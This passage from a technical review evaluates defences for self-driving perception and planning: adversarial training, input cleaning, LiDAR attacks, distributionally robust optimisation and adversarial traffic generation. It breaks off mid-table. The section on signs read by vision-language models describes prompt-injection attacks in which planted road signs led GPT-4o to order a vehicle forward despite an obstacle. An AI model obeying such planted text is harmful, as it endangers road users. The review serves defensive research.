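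They altered images with random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and a patch attack. For the signs, the patch attack was RP2, the method Eykholt and colleagues used for their stickers. For the distances, it was CAP-Attack, which alters the part of the picture showing the car ahead and updates the alteration from frame to frame. The team retrained a separate copy of each model on the images from each attack (416 sign images or 9,600 video frames) and tested it on images from the other three attacks. They trained one more copy on a quarter of the images from every attack combined, and tested it on another quarter.

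These are the detector's mAP50 scores for stop signs, in per cent:

| Retrained on | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undefended) | 70.49 | 72.65 | 95.09 | 88.97 |
| Random noise | – | 89.27 | 95.62 | 83.98 |
| FGSM | 94.46 | – | 95.13 | 87.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85 | 85.60 | – | 85.61 |
| RP2 | 55.13 | 40.78 | 88.13 | – |
| Mixture | 90.57 | 88.63 | 87.90 | 81.95 |

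Retraining on RP2 images lowered the detector's score under FGSM from 72.65 to 40.78 and under random noise from 70.49 to 55.13. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the detector learned the RP2 pattern and little that was useful against other perturbations. Retraining on noise or on gradient attacks transferred much better.

The mixture helped against random noise and FGSM, which had hurt the undefended detector most, but made the detector worse against Auto-PGD and RP2. All four retrained detectors tested on RP2 scored below the undefended one. The held-out quarter contains only about 100 sign images per attack, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but it is not encouraging that all four scored lower.

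The distance estimates improved more clearly. Without a defence, Auto-PGD caused a mean error of 34.45 m for cars less than 20 m away, so a car 15 m ahead could appear almost 50 m ahead. Mixed training reduced this error to 5.84 m. It also reduced the error from 18.34 m to 4.17 m under FGSM and from 29.62 m to 4.89 m under CAP-Attack.

One result, for random noise at long range, was much worse after mixed training. Random noise had hardly affected the original model, whose mean error at 60–80 m was 0.14 m. After mixed training, the mean error under the same noise was −43.04 m, so a car 70 m ahead would appear to be 27 m ahead and the system might brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved short-range estimates at the expense of long-range ones. However, the same model's mean errors at 60–80 m under the three stronger attacks were 0.16 m, 1.47 m and 0.79 m,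 all better than before training. A few wildly wrong frames or a mistake in the table seems more likely than a general loss of accuracy at long range.

The small mean errors also need caution, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Some of the means are negative, so Chen and colleagues must have averaged signed errors, which lets an estimate 10 m too long cancel one 10 m too short.

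### Old attacks on new models

Chen and colleagues give the usual min-max objective, but the procedure they describe is closer to ordinary training with extra images. They made a fixed set of altered images for each attack instead of recomputing the attack for every batch, then retrained on some sets and tested on others. They don't mention recomputing an attack against a retrained model. If they didn't, the table shows how well each new model resists attacks computed against the model it replaced. An attacker with access to the new model would compute a new attack against it.

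Some of the results also suggest that the attack images were fixed, not recomputed after retraining. Retraining on random noise protected the sign detector against FGSM better than retraining on Auto-PGD did (89.27 against 85.60). For distances under 20 m, retraining on random noise reduced the error under Auto-PGD to 7.43 m, while retraining on FGSM reduced it only to 16.83 m. Random noise is normally much weaker than a gradient attack, so training on it is unlikely to give this much protection against attacks computed on the retrained model. It could easily make an old attack less effective, though, because any retraining changes the weights.

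The Auto-PGD column has a different problem, which is that the attack lowered the undefended detector's score only to 95.09, while random noise lowered it to 70.49. An optimised attack should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same strength, because that noise is among the perturbations available to it. In Li and colleagues' tests, 20 steps of PGD left undefended detectors with scores near zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect when there is only one class to detect, but FGSM, a much cruder gradient attack, did far more damage on the same task. Probably either Auto-PGD was optimising the wrong objective or the noise was allowed much larger perturbations. In either case, a score of 95 under this attack is not evidence of robustness. Auto-PGD was the strongest attack on the distance model, so the fault seems limited to the sign experiment.

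The adversarial-training results also leave out clean images, so they don't show what the retraining cost in ordinary driving.

### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning leaves the model unchanged and processes each image before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Chen and colleagues tried four methods. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random. Diffusion repair uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a plausible clean image from the altered one.

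The table compares them with mixed adversarial training. The distance errors are means under Auto-PGD.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Stop-sign mAP50 under FGSM | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 72.65 | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 85.49 | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 74.04 | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 75.58 | About 20 ms |
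| Diffusion repair | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 97.81 | 1–2 s |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 88.63 | None |

Diffusion repair gave the best sign detection, with at least 93.74 mAP50 under every attack, including RP2. But each repair takes one to two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres. Repair also damaged images that hardly needed it. Under random noise, the mean distance error at 60–80 m went from 0.14 m before repair to −5.27 m after it.

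Randomisation worked nearly as well at close range but badly at long range. Chen and colleagues point out that a distant car covers few pixels, so random resizing and padding can destroy the details the model needs to judge how far away it is.

### LiDAR and attackers who know the defence

None of these cleaning results cover an attacker who expects the cleaning. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, tested this for LiDAR, which represents the scene as a cloud of points. Their strongest attack used PGD to move each point by up to 10 cm. They ran it on eight detectors using KITTI driving scenes and measured how much of its normal score each detector kept.

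The PointPillar detector kept only 7.28%. Rotating the altered point cloud before passing it to the detector raised the figure to 59.52%, but it fell back to 7.66% when the attacker included the rotation in the gradient calculation. Averaged over all eight detectors, the figures were 47.3% without a defence, 59.9% with rotation and 47.8% once the attacker allowed for it, so almost all of the benefit depended on the attacker not knowing about the rotation.

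The same study shows how a weak attack can make a detector look robust. Many LiDAR detectors divide space into small boxes, called voxels, and average the points in each one. The gradient is then the same for every point in a voxel, so a gradient attack pushes them all in the same direction and is much weaker. Two voxel-based detectors, SECOND and Part-A², kept 70.8% and 75.1% of their scores under attacks computed on the detectors themselves. They kept 49.8% and 52.6% under attacks computed on PointRCNN, which works with the raw points, and 48.1% and 47.4% under attacks computed on a network for a different task, labelling individual points.

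An attack borrowed from another model should normally be weaker than a white-box attack, which is computed on the target itself. If the borrowed attack is stronger, the white-box attack was poor and its result overstates the detector's robustness. Borrowed attacks are therefore a useful check on any defence, even when the defender assumes that the attacker has full access.

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training made LiDAR detectors more robust but less accurate on clean scenes, as it does with image detectors. They proposed a version that balances the losses on clean and altered scenes to reduce this drop in accuracy.

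### Training an end-to-end driving model

Earlier work on adversarial training for driving mostly dealt with one task at a time, such as LiDAR detection, 3D detection from a single camera or sensor fusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, applied it to UniAD and VAD, two networks that turn camera images into a planned path. UniAD has five modules, which track objects, map the road, predict motion, predict which areas other road users will occupy, and plan the path. Each module has its own loss $L_j$, but safety depends on the planned path.

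Their method, MA2T, adds a perturbation at the input of every module, so that $\delta_1$ changes the images and the others change the signals that pass between modules. All five perturbations aim to raise the total loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_j} \; \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_j\big(f_\theta(x, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_5)\big).$$

The training program then updates the network to reduce a weighted sum of the same losses, giving more weight to modules whose losses are falling more slowly. The adjustment was slight, with final weights of 1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping. Using the total loss to choose the perturbations seems to matter more, since the trained model was less robust when the team aimed each perturbation at its own module's loss, or all of them at the planning loss. For UniAD, three passes through the data were enough, and each took about a day.

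The team used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, to measure the average distance between the planned path and the correct one over the next three seconds. In the table, the "largest change" attack limits how much any one value can change, and the "total change" attack limits the sum of all changes. Both attacks use PGD.

| Model and training | Clean | Largest change limited | Total change limited |
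|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, standard | 1.08 m | 2.43 m | 1.56 m |
| UniAD, PGD training on the largest-change attack | 1.46 m | 2.00 m | 1.60 m |
| UniAD, MA2T | 1.28 m | 1.72 m | 1.55 m |
| VAD, standard | 0.73 m | 0.93 m | 1.11 m |
| VAD, PGD training on the largest-change attack | 1.26 m | 1.31 m | 1.29 m |
| VAD, MA2T | 1.08 m | 0.89 m | 1.09 m |

For UniAD, both kinds of training helped against the attack that limits the largest single change, and MA2T helped more. Neither made any real difference against the attack that limits the total change. MA2T also reduced the error under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 2.55 m to 1.78 m.

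The evidence for VAD is much less convincing. Zhang and colleagues tested four ordinary forms of adversarial training against six attacks, and in 23 of the 24 combinations VAD planned worse than with no defence. MA2T avoided this, but its largest gain over standard VAD in the white-box table is 0.11 m. The paper's text gives this as 0.58 m. MA2T also increased the error on clean inputs by 0.35 m.

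After MA2T, VAD's planning error was lower under attack (0.89 m) than on clean images (1.08 m). The strongest possible attack could not reduce the error, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The attack used may have raised the losses of other modules without harming the plan, which would make it a poor test of planning.

Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. The most damaging one altered the input of every module to distort the planned path. It raised standard UniAD's error to 5.97 m, which MA2T reduced to 2.48 m. An attacker at the roadside cannot reach the signals between modules, so this is a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Even so, the error with MA2T was more than twice that of standard UniAD on clean images.

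A closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator also added one precomputed noise pattern to all the camera images. The noise lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.42 to 37.91, and MA2T brought it back to 38.86. For VAD, the noise lowered the score from 37.72 to 25.64. The score after MA2T is 35.39 in the results table but 26.87 in the text, so MA2T recovered either most of the loss or very little of it. The comparison doesn't include runs of the MA2T-trained models without noise, so it doesn't show whether the training makes them drive worse when there is no attack.

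Adversarial training with MA2T also gave some protection against natural disturbances. On images with snow, frost, low contrast and other such disturbances, the model trained with MA2T planned better than the standard model and those trained with other forms of adversarial training, with an average improvement of 0.15 m.

Later work on end-to-end driving has mostly developed new attacks. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single, barely visible pattern that disturbed both steering and acceleration in three end-to-end systems. It caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest earlier method did. *AD²* (2026) criticises earlier studies for often assuming unrealistic white-box access, and focuses on detecting attacks instead of training against them.

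*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) made the surrounding vehicles behave adversarially instead of altering the images, so a perturbation budget does not describe the attack. UniAD and VAD drove well in ordinary simulated traffic and clearly worse among these vehicles. In one case UniAD began to swerve but still crashed. The test used the published models without adversarial training, and it is unclear whether training on image noise would have helped.

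### Signs that the model reads

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. DriveLM, for example, has such a model answer a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. If the model can read road signs, an attacker can put up a sign to feed it text.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) digitally inserted signs with misleading instructions into nuScenes images. With OpenAI's GPT-4o running DriveLM, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of trials. On images the researchers had not used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's action in 51.3% of trials on such images, but also in 33.1% without a sign.

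Printed signs were also tested on a small robotic vehicle with another robot blocking its way. The correct command was to stop, but GPT-4o produced a command to proceed in 87.8% of trials when the sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when it stood to the side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still followed the sign. This failure differs from the misread stop sign of 2017 because the model had recognised both the obstacle and the words correctly.

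A pixel budget cannot describe this attack, because distance in pixels has little to do with meaning. Covering the word "NO" on a "NO ENTRY" sign reverses the instruction, yet it changes far fewer pixels than repainting the whole sign in another colour, which leaves the instruction as it was. Burbano and colleagues also found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked, though they look quite different on camera. To cover the attack, a budget must be large enough to include a new sign, but it would then also allow changes that should alter what the car does.

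This is also a problem for the training objective, because adversarial training keeps the original label for every altered image, but a readable sign may change the correct answer. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three driving scenes that all contain the words "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs the car around a roadblock. In the second, it is unrelated to the car's route, and in the third, an attacker has placed it to send the car off a cliff. A model trained to ignore added text would wrongly ignore the sign at the roadblock.

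Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences and found that they severely reduced the use of helpful signs. Some models ignore most helpful text even without a defence. In one comparison, an agent based on GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text. Chang and colleagues' own defence uses one model to report the text in the scene, another to judge whether to follow it, and a third to plan. With this defence, the GPT-5 agent followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text, although an agent based on the smaller DeepSeek-VL followed only 38% of the helpful text. Most of these tests involved image editing and household robots, with driving as a case study.

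Nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial training against misleading road signs. Burbano and colleagues leave it to future work. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because it takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Their own defence for driving models covers noise and patches, but not readable instructions.

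Outside driving, several groups have worked on models that rely more on written words in a picture than on the objects in it. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists earlier defences that fine-tune the model or add a learned component. Its own method instead suppresses the parts of the network that respond to text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports better object classification than with trained defences. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text that could affect the answer with irrelevant words and checks whether the answer stays the same. It reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1% on general benchmarks.

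Those results may not carry over to a car. If the question is what the vehicle should do next, the text most likely to affect the answer includes every genuine road sign, and replacing it would remove information the driver is legally required to follow. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable devices, raises the same objection to telling a model to ignore all text. Burbano and colleagues also rule out accepting only authenticated signs on public roads, because a construction worker may hold up a board that no system has seen before and the car still has to obey it.

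## Can robust optimisation prepare a model for rare scenes?

Robust optimisation can reduce failures in rare scenes if the training data contain some such scenes or a simulator can generate them. The best evidence for driving comes from planning in simulated traffic. For perception, the theory is well developed, but very few results are on road scenes.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can make a model worse on rare scenes. Suppose a detector has a loss of 0.1 on each of 95 ordinary frames and 2.0 on each of five frames of roadworks at night. Its average loss is 0.195. A change to the weights that lowers the ordinary loss to 0.05 and raises the rare one to 2.9 brings the average down to 0.1925, so ordinary training favours it, although the detector is now much worse at roadworks. The mean loss over the worst 10% of frames, by contrast, rises from 1.05 to 1.475.

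Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible data distributions, known as the uncertainty set:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big].$$

If the uncertainty set contains only the training distribution, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the same as ordinary training. Versions of DRO differ mainly in which other distributions the set includes.

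### The worst tenth of the frames

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share α of the data. In the example, it is 1.05. CVaR is a form of DRO in which the uncertainty set contains every reweighting that gives no frame more than 1/α times its normal weight. With 100 frames and α = 10%, a frame can have at most a tenth of the total weight, so the worst distribution puts a tenth on each of the ten frames with the highest loss.

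Sorting the whole dataset after every update would be slow, but an equivalent formula avoids it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\beta \Big\{ \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, L-\beta)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here β is a threshold that the training program adjusts along with the model's weights. In the example the best threshold is 0.1. The five rare frames exceed it by 1.9 each, an average excess of 0.095 over all 100 frames. Dividing by α gives 0.95, and adding the threshold gives 1.05 again. Frames below the threshold contribute nothing to the gradient, so the model learns only from frames it currently handles badly, without anyone having to label them as rare.

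### Weights for day, night, rain and roadworks

Group DRO uses labels to group frames by scene type. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define the uncertainty set as every mixture of these groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective is to minimise the highest group loss.

Training only on the worst group at each step tends to be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and multiply it by a factor that grows with the group's loss $L_g$:

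$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

η sets how quickly the weights change. The table shows two updates for an invented driving dataset, with η = 0.5 and, for simplicity, fixed losses.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1 | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| Night | 0.4 | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| Rain | 0.6 | 25% | 21% | 15% |
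| Roadworks | 2.0 | 25% | 43% | 63% |

The real algorithm picks a group at random, draws a frame from it, updates that group's weight and then takes an ordinary training step multiplied by the new weight. Roadworks frames soon have the largest effect on the model. If their loss falls below that of rain frames, weight starts to move from roadworks to rain. This adds less than 5% to training time.

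A simpler and more common remedy is to show the model rare groups more often, with fixed weights based on how rare they are. If snow and roadworks are equally rare, they get equal weight, even if the detector already handles snow well. Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group was higher with group DRO than with fixed reweighting, at 91.4% against 88.0% on photographs of birds, 88.9% against 83.3% on photographs of celebrities, and 77.7% against 64.8% on pairs of sentences. On the sentence pairs, fixed reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (66.4%), apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

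### Large networks can memorise the rare frames

Group DRO often fails if a developer adds it to the usual training recipe without other changes. A large network can memorise its whole training set, including the rare frames, which brings the training loss for every group near zero. Group DRO then has almost no loss left to reduce, although the model may still fail on new examples from the rare groups.

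Sagawa and colleagues showed this on the same three tasks. In the bird task, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training set appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the celebrity task, the model predicts hair colour, and blond men are the smallest group. These are the accuracies on the worst group of test examples, in per cent:

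| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual recipe | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, usual recipe | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The weight penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, and for the birds that multiple was ten thousand times its usual size. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data. Both keep the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst bird group correctly even on the training images, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. With early stopping,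 group DRO lowered average accuracy by about one to three points.

According to the paper, group DRO brings no improvement without extra regularisation. This holds for two of the tasks, but on the bird task group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% with the usual training settings. Detectors may also need less regularisation than these classifiers, since they seldom fit every box in their training data exactly. I have found no test of this on driving data.

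Very small groups need a further correction, because a model's test loss on them tends to be much higher than its training loss. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in it, so a group of 100 roadworks frames would get ten times the correction of a group of 10,000 daytime frames. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird images from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

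### Changing the images as well as their weights

CVaR and group DRO change only how much the existing frames count. If the recordings contain no fog, any reweighting still gives fog a weight of zero. Schmidt and colleagues defined a corner case as an input with almost no probability under the training distribution, and reweighting does little for the inputs that fit this definition most closely.

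Wasserstein DRO also allows the frames themselves to change. The developer chooses a cost $c(x', x)$ for turning an image $x$ into $x'$, such as the sum of the squared pixel changes. The Wasserstein distance $W_c$ between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution $P$.

Nobody can search through all those distributions directly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual form, which turns the search into a separate problem for each image:

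$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(L(f_\theta(x'),y) - \gamma\, c(x',x)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The number γ sets how heavily changes are penalised. Suppose each unit of change raises the loss by 3 on one image and by 1 on another. The penalty is γ times the square of the change, and the average square may be at most ρ = 0.05. When γ is 5, the most harmful changes, after allowing for the penalty, are 0.3 and 0.1. Their average square is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05, exactly the amount allowed, and the average loss rises by (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. On the right-hand side, γρ is 0.25 and the average increase in loss minus the average penalty is also 0.25, so the total is again 0.5.

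If both images had the same limit of about 0.22, the average loss would rise by only 0.45. Wasserstein DRO thus concentrates the changes on the images where the model is most sensitive, while ordinary adversarial training sets a fixed limit for each image.

Adversarial training is the special case in which the distance between an image and its altered version is zero if every colour value stays within ε of the original, and infinite if any value goes further or the correct label changes. A distribution at a finite distance then can't contain an image altered by more than ε, and the penalty γ has no effect. The objective becomes the average of the worst loss within ε, which adversarial training minimises.

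In practice, Sinha and colleagues fix γ and drop ρ. They alter each image by gradient ascent to increase the loss minus a penalty for the change, weighted by γ, and then update the model on the altered image. This closely resembles adversarial training with PGD, except that a penalty replaces the hard limit, and it takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training. If the loss changes smoothly with the pixels and γ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably find. The method then also gives a certified bound on the worst-case loss. But the guarantee covers only small to moderate changes, and it doesn't apply to networks built from ReLUs, the most common activation function, because their loss is not smooth.

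In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) search for a harmful distribution of changes around each image to avoid training against one specific attack. A term in the objective keeps this distribution spread out.

None of this covers fog very well, because the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how plausible a road scene is. If fog shifts every colour value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance is about 90 times that of shifting every value by 8/255. An uncertainty set large enough for fog therefore also contains strong adversarial patterns that no weather would produce, and training against those may make a model much less accurate.

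### How CAT chooses a dangerous scene

Traffic simulators allow a more plausible kind of worst case, since they can change what other road users do instead of changing pixels. In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe closed-loop adversarial training for a driving policy, the model that turns observations into steering, throttle and brake commands. The objective again has a maximum and a minimum:

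$$\max_\pi \; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; J(\pi, f),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of policy π in traffic that behaves according to $f$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains realistic traffic behaviour. The reward counts progress towards the destination and subtracts a penalty for a collision.

Each scene begins as nine seconds of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, reconstructed in a simulator called MetaDrive. One other vehicle acts as the opponent. The program keeps the first second of the recording, and a model trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths the opponent could take afterwards, each with a probability $P_i$. It compares these paths with the learning car's five most recent attempts at the scene, which have probabilities $P_j$, and gives each path the score

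$$S_i = P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j\, C_{ij}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is zero if the two vehicles never touch and $0.99^k$ if they collide at time step $k$, so later collisions, which are less certain, get less weight. The opponent takes the path with the highest score.

Suppose all five attempts are equally likely, and ignore the small discount for late collisions. A path with probability 30% that hits the car in one attempt scores 0.06. A path with probability 10% that hits it in four attempts scores 0.08, so the program chooses it over the first. A bizarre swerve with probability 1% scores only 0.01 even if it hits the car every time, so the prediction model limits how strange the attack can be.

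The simulator then runs the scene with the opponent on the chosen path. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards, and the program adds the new attempt to the record for that scene. If the car has learned to brake for a sudden lane change, the program next searches for a path that hits a braking car. Generating a scene takes about three seconds, compared with two to three minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method, which matters when training involves thousands of scenes.

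Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on another 100. A policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 19.89% of the recorded test scenes, and one trained with CAT crashed in 13.43%. When CAT controlled an opponent in the test scenes, the crash rates were 43.33% and 28.15%. Generating all the attacks before training, against the car's recorded path, helped much less, with crash rates of 17.15% in the recorded scenes and 36.96% with the CAT-controlled opponent, so much of the benefit came from adapting the attacks to the current policy.

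These crash rates are still very high for nine-second scenes, though the researchers chose scenes with complex interactions and gave the policy no separate safety system. All the opponents were vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists would need a different prediction model.

### Scenes the car can survive

An opponent that always looks for a collision can create scenes that no driver could survive. The car then gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it either learns nothing or learns to drive too timidly. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignADV, a method meant to remove such scenes. It runs a rule-based expert driver through the generated scenes and adjusts the generator to produce more of those that the expert survives. Unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%, while the average closest approach stayed at about 0.58 seconds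 from a collision.

AlignADV also changes how often the driving policy trains on each scene. A second model predicts the current policy's chance of success in a scene, $\hat p$, and the scene gets a weight of $1-\hat p$. A scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight times as often as one with 90%. This resembles DRO, but uses predicted failures instead of group labels.

The table gives crash rates in per cent for CAT and AlignADV. The two studies used similar but not identical sets of scenes.

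| Study | Training | Recorded traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded traffic only | 19.89 | 43.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CAT | 13.43 | 28.15 |
| Mei and colleagues | Recorded traffic only | 18.65 | 40.31 |
| Mei and colleagues | CAT | 15.95 | 35.77 |
| Mei and colleagues | Solvable scenes, random order | 14.79 | 33.27 |
| Mei and colleagues | Full AlignADV | 11.80 | 31.37 |

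On recorded traffic, CAT lowered the crash rate by 2.7 percentage points in the 2026 study, compared with 6.5 in the original. The gain from solvable scenes alone is also small relative to the variation between training runs, which was 1.3 to 2.6 points. Choosing scenes by predicted failure seems to matter more. With the same solvable scenes, ranking them by a fixed measure of difficulty gave a crash rate of 14.70% and ranking them by past performance gave 14.85%, both about the same as random order.

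However, the 4% probably understates how often unsolvable scenes occurred under CAT. The counts match 32 candidate paths for each of the study's 480 scenes, and CAT selects the most dangerous likely path from each 32. Unsolvable paths could therefore be a small share of the candidates but a much larger share of the training scenes.

Other recent work also concerns planning. *Adv-BMT* (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent on generated collisions and tested it on 100 recorded scenes and 100 altered ones, where it had a lower total cost than the comparison methods. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) argues that objectives like CAT's may bias training towards worst-case scenes without showing which sequence of training scenes produces lasting improvement.

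### Very little evidence on perception

The crash rates above don't measure whether a camera model can recognise a rare object. CAT's policy sensed its surroundings with a simulated two-dimensional LiDAR, so it never had to find a pedestrian in a dark or blurred image. It learned to respond to a dangerous vehicle that its sensor could already measure.

The image-recognition evidence for group DRO comes from classifying birds and hair colour, not road scenes. *Robust Object Detection for Autonomous Driving via Curriculum-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) aims to improve detection of rare classes and performance in fog, rain and poor light, but it does not test group DRO. It uses reinforcement learning, and the "group" in its title is a set of outputs that the training program compares, not a group of scenes. It claims better accuracy on rare classes. A direct test of group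 DRO would compare it with ordinary training and fixed reweighting on the same driving detector, and report AP50 for each group.

### Rare groups without labels

The need for labels limits group DRO more in driving than in the bird task. Tagging frames as night or rain is easy, but a detector may fail only on wet roadworks at night with headlights shining into the camera. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 groups. With 100,000 frames, the average group has fewer than 100 frames, and many groups will be empty.

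Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can still work when the groups are somewhat wrong, so a developer doesn't need a perfect list of them. CVaR needs no list, and AlignADV's predictor finds difficult scenes from the policy's behaviour. The predictor was right about success or failure 73% of the time, and of the tenth of scenes it rated most likely to end in failure, 88.5% did. Neither CVaR nor AlignADV can give weight to a kind of scene that is missing from both the recordings and the generator.

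Methods without group labels are also more vulnerable to mistakes in the ordinary labels. If an annotator has missed a cyclist, the detector incurs a high loss for correctly drawing a box. Suppose three of 100 frames have wrong labels and a loss of 4 each, while five difficult frames have a loss of 2 each. The worst 5% then consists of the three mislabelled frames and two difficult ones, and the mislabelled frames account for three quarters of its loss. CVaR training would push the model towards repeating the labelling mistakes.

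Group DRO averages the loss within each group, which dilutes the effect of a few wrong labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong in every group, all the groups' losses rise by about the same amount and the same group remains the worst. Averaging helps less if annotators make more mistakes at night, because the night group may then keep a high loss that training can't remove. Developers can cap the loss of any single frame or have people check the frames with the highest losses. A cap also reduces the influence of truly difficult frames, so I think checking is better when there are few enough frames to check.

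### Caution and realism

A larger uncertainty set does not always make a better model. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very broad sets lead to pessimistic models that prepare for implausible distributions, so they restrict the set to mixtures of known groups. For example, in the CAT driving experiments, training against opponents controlled by simple, aggressive rules reduced the crash rate in recorded traffic from 19.89% to 15.61%, but it also reduced the share of the route the car completed from 72.91% to 62.42%. With CAT, the car completed 72.47%.

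Later tests are less favourable to CAT. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, found that a CAT-trained car drove about 22% more slowly in their adversarial scenes than one trained on recorded traffic, and completed slightly less of its route. Their generator, SAGE, lets the developer set the balance between danger and realism. Training starts with mild scenes, which gradually become more aggressive and more frequent. The SAGE-trained car collided in 31% of the scenes, compared with 37% for the CAT-trained car and 44% for the car trained without adversarial scenes. It also drove slightly faster than the car trained without adversarial scenes.

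The size of a planner's uncertainty set can also depend on how confident the car's perception model is. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) tests a planner that limits a CVaR measure of risk and uses a smaller set when confidence is high. In high-confidence cases, it drove less cautiously and reached its destination more often than planners with ordinary CVaR or Wasserstein constraints. It became more cautious when it encountered a motorbike, which was not in the perception model's training data. The method relies on the perception model being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, but an adversarial example can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

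SAGE also addresses the realism of generated scenes. Against a car that repeats its recorded path, CAT caused a collision in 94.85% of scenes and SAGE in 76.15%. But CAT's opponents had a penalty of 8.94 for unnatural behaviour and 9.08 for crossing road lines, compared with 1.43 and 1.08 for SAGE. CAT's prediction model evidently restrains the opponent less than expected from its design. Nie and colleagues chose these penalties and trained SAGE to reduce unnatural behaviour and stay within the map's limits, which partly explains its lower penalties.

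A fairer check is to test each policy on scenes from a generator it did not train with. These are the collision rates that Nie and colleagues found:

| Trained with | CAT's scenes | Rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
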